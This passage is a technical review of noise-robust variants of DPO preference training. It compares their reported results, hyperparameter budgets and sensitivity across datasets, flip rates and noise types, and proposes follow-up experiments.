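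In Luo and colleagues' simulations, grid size affected the results. They searched 18 combinations for RW-DPO (six cuts by three saturation weights) and between three and seven values for each baseline. They also report results for RW-DPO with shorter lists. The errors below are averages over random flip rates from 10 to 40%, and every method had clean validation labels.

| Method | Candidates | Relative error |
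|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 18 | 0.381 |
| Copas | 3 to 7 | 0.385 |
| RW-DPO | 6 | 0.393 |
| Mean-shift | 3 to 7 | 0.393 |
| PLC-DPO | 3 | 0.394 |
| rDPO | 3 to 7 | 0.406 |
| Trimmed | 3 to 7 | 0.410 |
| RW-DPO | 3 | 0.420 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.632 |

The mean-shift method gives suspicious pairs their own correction terms, and the trimmed method discards them. RW-DPO comes first with 18 candidates. With six, it falls behind Copas and ties with mean-shift. With the three cuts that Luo and colleagues used for the language model, it falls behind all five other corrections in the table. It keeps its large gain over DPO in all three cases, but it leads the other robust methods only with 18 candidates.

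The hyperparameter values tried matter as well as their number. With no flipped labels, DPO had an error of 0.162, while Copas had 0.311 and rDPO had 0.445. Copas and rDPO both become DPO at ε = 0, and clean validation labels would almost certainly have led to that value being selected here, so it was apparently not among the values tried. This makes RW-DPO's error of 0.178 look better than it would if the tuning for Copas and rDPO had included ε = 0.

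Methods with different settings can't all be given the same list of values to try, but they can be given the same number of runs. If RW-DPO gets 18 runs, DPO can use its 18 to try three values of β, three learning rates, and one or two epochs. The extra runs then go to the settings that matter most for DPO. A paper can fix β if its claim is about users who won't tune it, but it should say that the gain is over DPO at that β.

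### Expected best score for each budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good a method's best run is likely to be after n random tries, for every n up to the number of stored runs. This replaces one comparison at an arbitrary budget with a curve for each method. Sort the B stored scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_B. Their estimate is

expected best of n = Σ vᵢ · [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

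The bracket is the probability that the best of n draws is the i-th score. The formula assumes that the same stored run can come up more than once. This makes the estimate too low on average, as Tang, Lee and colleagues pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020). Drawing each run at most once gives the unbiased version

expected best of n = Σ vᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

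In an invented example, six DPO runs have win rates of 36, 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56 against a fixed opponent, and six runs of a new method N have win rates of 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 against the same opponent. The gain is N's expected best win rate minus DPO's.

| Number of tries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.0 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| N | 52.5 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
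| Gain | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

N is clearly better for someone who can do only one or two runs, and DPO is slightly better for someone who can do five. A paper that compared six runs of N with one typical DPO run would report a gain of 9 points, which neither user would get.

The choice of formula matters here, because the two curves don't cross within six tries under the 2019 version. After six tries, that version gives DPO 54.2 and N 54.6, although DPO's best stored run is 56. But Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the unbiased version had higher variance and that the biased estimates led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. With only a few dozen runs, the end of the curve depends on one or two scores under either formula, so a crossing there means little.

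A curve also applies only to the search that produced its runs. If half the DPO runs used β = 0.3 or 0.5 and no user would try those values, the curve makes DPO look harder to tune than it is. Selecting the best run inflates the upper end of each curve, as it does any best score.

### One configuration for several datasets

A user may also want settings that work on several datasets without a new search. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) proposed a measure for this in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They train an algorithm with many configurations in several environments, put the scores on a common scale, and calculate

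sensitivity = average over environments of the best score in each − best average score of any single configuration

The first term measures performance when the algorithm is tuned separately for each environment, and the second measures performance with one shared configuration. The difference is how much performance the algorithm loses without separate tuning. Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to variants of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and concluded that some reported improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning.

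For preference learning, datasets would replace environments. The experimenter would train both DPO and the new method with every configuration on every dataset, and measure win rates against a fixed opponent for each dataset. If the new method scores better than DPO with separate tuning but worse with a shared configuration, only users who can tune would get the gain.

Luo and colleagues' simulations can serve as a small example, with different flip rates in place of different datasets. The table gives RW-DPO's relative error under random flips at three fixed cuts, where lower is better.

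| Cut c | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.409 | 0.368 | 0.497 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.537 | 0.756 | 0.479 |
| 1.25 | 0.241 | 0.422 | 0.622 | 0.810 | 0.524 |

The best shared cut is c = 1, with an average error of 0.479. Choosing the best cut at each flip rate gives 0.455, so the sensitivity is 0.024. DPO's average error is 0.632, so RW-DPO keeps 0.153 of its 0.177 gain without separate tuning for each flip rate. The sensitivity depends on how finely the user can tune. When Luo and colleagues chose among the same three cuts separately for every simulated dataset, the average error fell to 0.420, which is 0.059 lower than with the shared cut.

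For language models, chance variation between runs would inflate the measure, because the first term uses the best score on each dataset, while the second uses a single configuration for all of them. Suppose a method has five equally good configurations, four datasets and a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. Its true sensitivity is zero, but the measured sensitivity would average 1.4 points. Running several seeds per configuration, or scoring the chosen configurations on a second set of runs, would reduce this error. Cho and colleagues trained each method with one fixed recipe on several datasets, which tests a single shared configuration but doesn't show how much any method would gain from separate tuning.

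### Why papers disagree about Dr. DPO

The same baseline can look strong in one paper and weak in another, as Dr. DPO does. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety, and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the answers. Dr. DPO's win rate was 10 to 13 points above DPO's on all four base models. Wang and colleagues also found Dr. DPO clearly better than DPO. But Cho and colleagues, who measured win rates directly against DPO trained on the same data, found almost no gain.

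| Source | Training data | Added flips | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Dialogue | 0% | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Dialogue | 40% | 69.8 | 81.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0% | 75.8 | 88.9 |
| Cho and colleagues | Nectar-60k | 0% | 50 | 46.2 |
| Cho and colleagues | Nectar-60k | 30% | 50 | 54.3 |
| Cho and colleagues | ORPO-mix-40k | 0% | 50 | 50.8 |
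| Cho and colleagues | ORPO-mix-40k | 30% | 50 | 51.9 |

The sizes of the gains aren't comparable because the opponents differ, but a method that helps as much as it does in the first three rows should not score around 50 in the last four.

The settings could explain this. For two pairs with margins m and −m, Dr. DPO's weights have the ratio e^(m/β′), and m is proportional to β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore has the same effect on this ratio as raising β′ tenfold. With β′ = 1 and log-ratios that differ by 10, the earlier split of 73 to 27 at β = 0.1 becomes 52 to 48 at β = 0.01, which is close to plain DPO's equal weighting. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.01 and took method-specific settings from the original papers. If they kept a β′ intended for a larger β, their Dr. DPO runs may have barely corrected for noise.

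There are other possible causes. Safety labels may be easier to learn than general preferences, so the model's own judgement, on which Dr. DPO relies, may be more accurate. The experiments used three judges and compared the answers against opponents of very different strength. The datasets also contain unknown amounts of natural noise. Chance is less of a concern for the safety results, which agree across four models, than for the Nectar-60k results, where a 4-point gap is less than two standard deviations of a single run.

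DPO baselines may differ in quality. On Qwen2.5-7B with no added label flips, Liu and colleagues report win rates of 67.7 for cDPO, 75.8 for DPO and 82.7 for rDPO. cDPO limits the margins and rDPO keeps pushing them up, so this order could mean that the labels contain a lot of natural noise. It could also mean that the DPO settings were too conservative, in which case a smaller β or a longer run might close some of the gap to rDPO and Dr. DPO.

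The papers agree much more about cDPO. It did worse than DPO on three of the four base models in the safety experiments, at every flip rate in Luo and colleagues' runs, and on average for all three models that Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without added flips. Devanathan and colleagues also found it worse at every rate of added flips, and DPO stayed ahead after they tuned β for both methods at 5% flips. However, wrong labels barely changed scores on their benchmark, so it can't be used to test whether a method reduces the harm they do. With labels from GPT-4 Turbo, DPO scored 6.99 on clean data and 6.98 with 75% of the labels flipped.

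A small experiment could test the explanation for Dr. DPO by training six configurations on Nectar-60k with 30% flips, each with several seeds: DPO at β = 0.01 and 0.1, and Dr. DPO at both values of β with β′ = 0.1 and 1. If Dr. DPO clearly beats DPO at (β, β′) = (0.1, 1) and (0.01, 0.1) but not at (0.01, 1), the mismatch between β and β′ is the likely cause. If Dr. DPO shows no gain in any configuration, the difference more likely lies in the data or the judge.

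## Repeating the test at other noise rates, noise types and datasets

A gain over a well-tuned baseline has still been measured at only one flip rate, with one kind of label error, on one dataset. Users rarely know the flip rate of their own data, and their annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be random. To find out whether the published hyperparameters work under other conditions, an experimenter has to repeat the comparison under those conditions, first without retuning and then after retuning.

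### One threshold at several flip rates

RW-DPO reduces the weight of more pairs when the cut c is lower. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tried three fixed cuts under two kinds of noise. They flipped labels either at random or more often on pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the gain, which here is DPO's relative error minus RW-DPO's, so a negative gain means RW-DPO had the larger error.

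| Flips | DPO's error | c = 1.25 | c = 1 | c = 0.85 | c chosen for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% | 0.364 | 0.123 | 0.087 | −0.045 | 0.145 |
| Random, 20% | 0.563 | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.195 | 0.259 |
| Random, 30% | 0.728 | 0.106 | 0.191 | 0.231 | 0.263 |
| Random, 40% | 0.872 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.181 |
| By feature, 10% | 0.407 | 0.127 | 0.080 | −0.059 | 0.145 |
| By feature, 20% | 0.602 | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.121 | 0.205 |
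| By feature, 30% | 0.759 | 0.075 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.144 |
| By feature, 40% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 0.005 | −0.057 | 0.036 |

At 10% random flips, c = 1.25 gives the largest gain of the three fixed cuts, while c = 0.85 does worse than DPO. At 30%, the order of the cuts reverses, so someone who tuned c at 10% would choose the value that does worst of the three at 30%. The best of the three cuts also depends on the type of noise. At 30% flips, it is 0.85 if the flips are random and 1 if they depend on the feature.

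The likely reason is that a fixed cut applies a fixed amount of correction. Random flips shrink the margins that DPO learns, and reducing the weight of contradicted pairs enlarges those margins again. A low cut also removes clean labels on close pairs, where the weaker response sometimes wins fairly, which inflates the margins further. With 10% flips there is little shrinkage to undo, so c = 0.85 makes the margins too large.

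The language-model runs show part of the same pattern. With c = 0.85, RW-DPO flagged 12.8, 15.2 and 17.9% of pairs at flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%, so flags rose by only 40% while flipped labels tripled. At 10% flips, about three-quarters of the flagged pairs had correct labels. RW-DPO's win rate still exceeded DPO's by 7.5, 12.0 and 20.6 points, so the excess flags did no obvious harm. But Luo and colleagues tried higher values of c only at 20% flips, so we don't know whether one would have done better at 10%.

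Retuning the cut c for each dataset lowers the error, but only part of the gain comes from adapting to the flip rate. Under random flips, using the best cut for each flip rate lowers the average error by 0.024 compared with using one shared cut, while choosing a cut for each simulated dataset lowers it by 0.059. The datasets also differed in their number of pairs (2,000 or 8,000), number of features (10 or 50) and typical size of the true margins. Knowing the exact flip rate would therefore give a user less than half of the improvement from retuning.

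Retuning doesn't guarantee a gain either, even with the clean validation labels that Luo and colleagues used. The chosen cut beat DPO on 89 to 97% of the datasets with random flips, but on only 74% of those with 40% feature-dependent flips. The candidates also have to include cuts that suit the flip rates a user might meet. At 40% random flips, the full search, which included cuts as low as 0.25, reached an error of 0.612, while choosing among the three cuts gave 0.691.

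### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

For rDPO, the effect of a wrong ε follows from the loss. If the better response has a true preference probability of p, random flips at rate ρ change the share of labels in its favor to p′ = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p). The expected rDPO loss is then lowest where

σ(m) = (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

When ε = ρ, this gives back p. The table shows the probability that rDPO aims for on pairs with p = 90%.

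| ε | 20% of labels flipped | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 74% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 80% | no finite optimum |
| 0.2 | 90% | no finite optimum |
| 0.25 | 98% | no finite optimum |
| 0.3 | no finite optimum | no finite optimum |

A user who has to guess ε should guess low, because too high a value does more harm than too low a value. If ε is too low, rDPO corrects only part of the noise, and in the worst case (ε = 0) it is DPO. If ε is too high, the formula can reach 100% or more. The expected loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the margin up until the learning-rate schedule ends. On clean labels, ε = 0.1 causes this for every pair with a true preference of 90% or more.

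Luo and colleagues' simulations without flipped labels fit this account. The search for rDPO apparently left out ε = 0, and rDPO's error was 0.445, higher than DPO's 0.162 and even higher than rDPO's own error with 30% of labels flipped (0.436). The Copas likelihood has the same target probabilities as rDPO but doesn't reward larger margins without limit, and its error was lower, at 0.311. cDPO makes margins too small instead, and its error was 0.239.

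In these simulations, every correction did worse than DPO on clean labels, though RW-DPO did only slightly worse. But in the language-model runs without added flips, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both beat DPO. Either UltraFeedback's own labels contain enough errors for correction to help, or the two methods have a benefit unrelated to noise.

The simulations don't give rDPO's error at each value of ε, and the language-model runs used only ε = ρ. A direct test would train rDPO with ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at added flip rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30%. With three seeds, the 16 combinations would take 48 runs, or about 154 hours at the 3.2 hours per run that RW-DPO needed. The four combinations with ε = 0 are DPO and supply the baseline at each flip rate. The results could also suggest how noisy the original labels are. If 10% of them were randomly flipped, the matching values of ε would be 0.1, 0.18, 0.26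 and 0.34, each higher than the added rate.

### Three radii of DPO-PRO at three noise levels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, crossed a setting with the flip rate in this way. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a probability q that the first response is better, which can come from repeated votes or a reward model. For each pair, it trains on the least favourable probability within a distance of √(radius · q(1 − q)) from q. Except near 0 and 1, where the method clips the probability, this adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

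penalty = √(radius · q(1 − q)) · |m|

DPO-PRO's penalty resembles cDPO's ε·m, but it is weaker for pairs with a clear preference. When q is 70%, DPO's target is 70%, while DPO-PRO's is 66%, 62% and 56% at radii of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1. DPO-PRO therefore adds to the shrinkage toward 50% that flips cause, whereas rDPO is designed to undo it.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. The same reward model supplied the preference probabilities and scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average reward.

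| Method | No flips | "Low" noise | "High" noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877.0 | 729.1 | 400.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 897.7 | 753.8 | 419.1 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 923.7 | 713.0 | 446.7 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 912.7 | 695.0 | 499.6 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 781.3 | 656.3 | 499.4 |

All three radii beat DPO at high noise and lose to it at low noise. Comparing these results with other studies requires converting the noise levels to flip rates. Kim and colleagues add noise by replacing the true preference probability q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q), which is the formula for random flips, so α is the flip rate. Low noise is 30% flips, the highest rate that many other studies test. High noise is 60% flips, which turns a true preference of 90% into 42%, so most labels favour the worse response.

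When 60% of the labels are flipped, a model does better if it learns less from them. With a large enough radius, the best margin for every uncertain pair is zero, and the model stays as it was before preference learning. Kim and colleagues don't report that starting model's score. If it is above 500, the best response to this noise is to skip preference learning. The high-noise column is therefore weak evidence of robustness at realistic flip rates.

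At a 30% flip rate, the only noisy condition comparable with other work, DPO-PRO lost to DPO at every radius on all three of the paper's measures: average reward, win rate according to the reward model, and win rate with GPT-4o-mini as judge. These results, from Kim and colleagues' table, contradict their statement that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures. Dr. DPO beat DPO on all three measures at the same flip rate.

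With no flips, radii of 0.008 and 0.03 raised the average reward, but the same radii lowered it at 30% flips and raised it again at 60%. There is no obvious reason for this pattern, and chance may account for some of it because each score comes from a single run.

### Why random flips are the easy case

Random flips reduce every preference in the same way, so a single rate, ε, is enough to correct for them. When flips depend on the responses, the rate varies across the data, and the average may not be right for any part of it.

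Suppose annotators like short answers. The better response is longer in half of the pairs, and annotators mislabel 40% of those pairs and none of the others, so the overall flip rate is 20%. If the better response has a true preference probability of 90% in every pair, annotators choose it 58% of the time when it is longer and 90% when it is shorter. With ε = 0.2, rDPO's optimum is 63% for the first group, and it has no finite optimum for the second. rDPO therefore produces a stronger preference for short answers than DPO does, even though ε equals the average flip rate.

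In Luo and colleagues' simulations with feature-dependent flips, DPO's estimate pointed 16, 24, 37 and 58 degrees away from the true direction at flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, compared with 9 degrees when trained on clean labels. rDPO's direction was almost identical to DPO's at every rate. RW-DPO did slightly better at 10, 20 and 30%, with errors of 14, 22 and 36 degrees, but was no better than DPO at 40%.

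These flips were harmful only because the features had a skewed distribution. With symmetric features, the same flipping rule left DPO's direction intact, and the methods behaved as they did under random flips. An experimenter should therefore check that a rule for patterned flips biases DPO before treating it as a hard test.

Methods that use the model's own margins to assess labels can also go wrong if the model has already learned the annotators' bias, because its margins then favor the biased labels over the correct ones. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the label flips consistently point in one wrong direction. DPO moves in that direction, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays near it.

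Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), who are not the group behind PLC-DPO, found a case in *Learning Where It Matters* in which this may have happened to Dr. DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on HH-RLHF and flipped labels by response length to favor shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO's accuracy on the test pairs fell below DPO's. Once the model prefers short answers, Dr. DPO gives extra weight to the labels that favor them, including the flipped ones.

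With 20% of preference labels flipped at random on Mistral-7B, Dr. DPO did almost as well as GAPO, the method Cho, Kim and Kim propose. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.4 and 27.8, compared with 25.1 for SimPO. GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. GAPO also had the highest accuracy under length-dependent flips, but that test measured accuracy on existing pairs, so it doesn't show how GAPO or Dr. DPO affects the length or quality of the model's own answers.

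### What is known about real errors

How well any method can detect flipped labels also depends on which pairs they fall on, so two experiments with the same 10% flip rate can differ greatly in difficulty. Luo and colleagues consider a label that is equally likely to be clean or flipped, on a pair whose true reward difference is d. They show that even someone who knows d will misjudge whether the label was flipped at least 1/(1 + e^|d|) of the time, which is 27% at d = 1 and 5% at d = 3. Flips are harder to detect on close pairs because they look like ordinary disagreement. When Luo and colleagues flipped only labels on very easy pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and fewer than 1% of the clean labels.

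Real errors are probably more common on close pairs, as in the model Im and Li used, but careless clicks can cause errors on easy ones too. Annotators also often disagree when nobody has made an error. Cho and colleagues, who designed PLC-DPO, used MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair. Of the pairs the team analysed, annotators were unanimous on 4,413 (42%), split on 4,774, and mostly called a tie on 1,274. Random flips don't imitate this kind of uncertainty.

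PLC-DPO has a separate verdict for ties, but the average weight of that verdict rose only slightly with the disagreement, from 8.1% on unanimous pairs to 9.0% on split pairs and 10.0% on majority ties. In a stronger test, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback with pairs whose responses had equal scores and trained both PLC-DPO and DPO on the result. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 58.3 with no added ties, 59.7 with 10% and 68.5 with 30%, so the same recipe also helped with noise other than flipped labels.

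PLC-DPO's gains under random flips may not come from finding the flips. Luo and colleagues calculated how much of each method's correction fell on flipped pairs at flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%. For RW-DPO the shares were 26, 43 and 51%. For PLC-DPO they were 10, 20 and 30%, the same as if the correction were spread at random, yet its win rate stayed near 54%. Cho and colleagues' own measurements of PLC-DPO look much better. With 20% of labels flipped, the flip verdict had an average weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others.

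The two results may differ because Luo and colleagues used the final model, which could already have memorised many wrong labels after two epochs. But if PLC-DPO improves results without identifying the flipped labels, its success against random flips is weak evidence of how it would handle biased ones.

To compare noise types, an experimenter can hold the overall flip rate at 20% and flip labels at random in one dataset, by response length in another, and only on close pairs in a third. UltraFeedback suits this comparison because it includes a quality score for each response. The report should also give the flip rate within each affected group, because most of a group's labels can be wrong even when the overall rate is only 30%.

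### The same recipes on four datasets

Cho and colleagues trained six robust methods on four datasets without retuning and compared each with DPO trained on the same data. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k | All 57 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
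| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |

A cell is one combination of dataset, base model and benchmark. The 57 cells come from only ten combinations of dataset and base model, so they are far fewer than 57 independent tests. Results also differ widely between datasets, which the overall average doesn't show. rDPO comes second because of HH-Golden, and without that dataset its average is 47.1, a loss to DPO. PLC-DPO's gain comes entirely from UltraFeedback and HH-Golden. It is about even with DPO on the other two datasets, and all eight of its losses are on those two with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

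Fixed recipes are a fair test of transfer because many users apply published settings to their own data. Someone who chose ROPO for its score of 59.6 on UltraFeedback and then trained on Nectar-60k would, on average, get a much worse model than with DPO. But the test can't separate the effects of the method from those of its settings. For example, the share of pairs that ROPO removes may suit UltraFeedback but discard too many good pairs elsewhere.

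It is tempting to explain the table by the amount of noise in each dataset, but several of the results don't fit:

- HH-Golden replaces the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with better ones, so its labels should be more reliable. Yet rDPO and PLC-DPO have their largest gains there. On Qwen2.5-7B, rDPO scored 78.5 after training on HH-Golden and only 52.0 after training on the original HH-RLHF, which is noisier.
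- Cho and colleagues describe Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k as comparatively clean. If clean labels were enough to make ROPO fail, it should fail on both, but it scored 48.9 on ORPO-mix-40k.
- On the three Nectar-60k benchmarks that all base models share, ROPO averaged 17.6 with Qwen2.5-7B, 36.3 with Mistral-7B and 46.7 with Llama-3-8B. The labels were the same for all three.

The opponent changes with the dataset too. With Mistral-7B trained on HH-Golden, PLC-DPO won 99.4% of the HH-RLHF prompts against DPO and rDPO won 98.9%, while the other four methods scored between 48 and 52. The DPO model probably failed badly on these prompts, and the four methods closest to it failed in the same way. (If the rDPO here is really the length-control method, its result on HH-Golden may have more to do with length than with wrong labels.)

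The quality of the responses also matters, because even a correctly labelled pair of poor responses trains the model on poor text. On HH-RLHF, every method eventually got worse as training continued, which Cho and colleagues attribute to responses that are worse than what the model could already write. The size of PLC-DPO's gain therefore depends on when training stops. When training was 45% complete, its win rate on this dataset's own prompts was 87.8, against 62.0 to 73.8 for the baselines.

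Flipping labels within a single dataset separates noise from these other differences. Cho and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on the two cleaner datasets and averaged the win rates over three benchmarks.

| Method | Nectar, no flips | 20% | 30% | ORPO-mix, no flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 48.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 40.2 | 41.5 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
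| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

This is much better evidence that ROPO and PLC-DPO resist random flips, because the prompts, responses and recipes stay the same. The DPO opponent also trained on the flipped labels and presumably got worse, so the rise from 25.9 to 69.3 doesn't mean that ROPO wrote better answers after training on worse labels. Scoring every model against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as Luo and colleagues did, would separate changes in ROPO from changes in its opponent. On ORPO-mix, rDPO did worse against DPO as more labels were flipped, whereas in Luo and colleagues' runs its lead over DPO grew from 3.5 to 5.5 points. Either ε was badly set or the two papers tested different methods.

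DPO-PRO's results also changed with the dataset at a fixed flip rate. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to write reward functions for allocating a limited number of phone calls from health workers in a maternal health programme in India. With 30% of labels flipped and a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO's win rate was 63.9 and DPO's was 45.0. On UltraFeedback, DPO-PRO did worse than DPO with the same radius and flip rate. But the health results may be unreliable, because DPO-PRO's win rate there was only 35.3 without any flips, and there is no good reason for wrong labels to raise it by 29 points.

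None of these experiments retuned the methods for each dataset, so a poor result could mean either that a method fails on new data or that its recipe doesn't fit that data. A small second search on every dataset, with the same number of runs for DPO and each rival, would help separate the two. For ROPO on Nectar-60k, the search could try removing several smaller shares of the data. If one of them brought the win rate back to about 50, the problem was the recipe, which a user could fix. If none did, that would be a reason to avoid ROPO on data like this.
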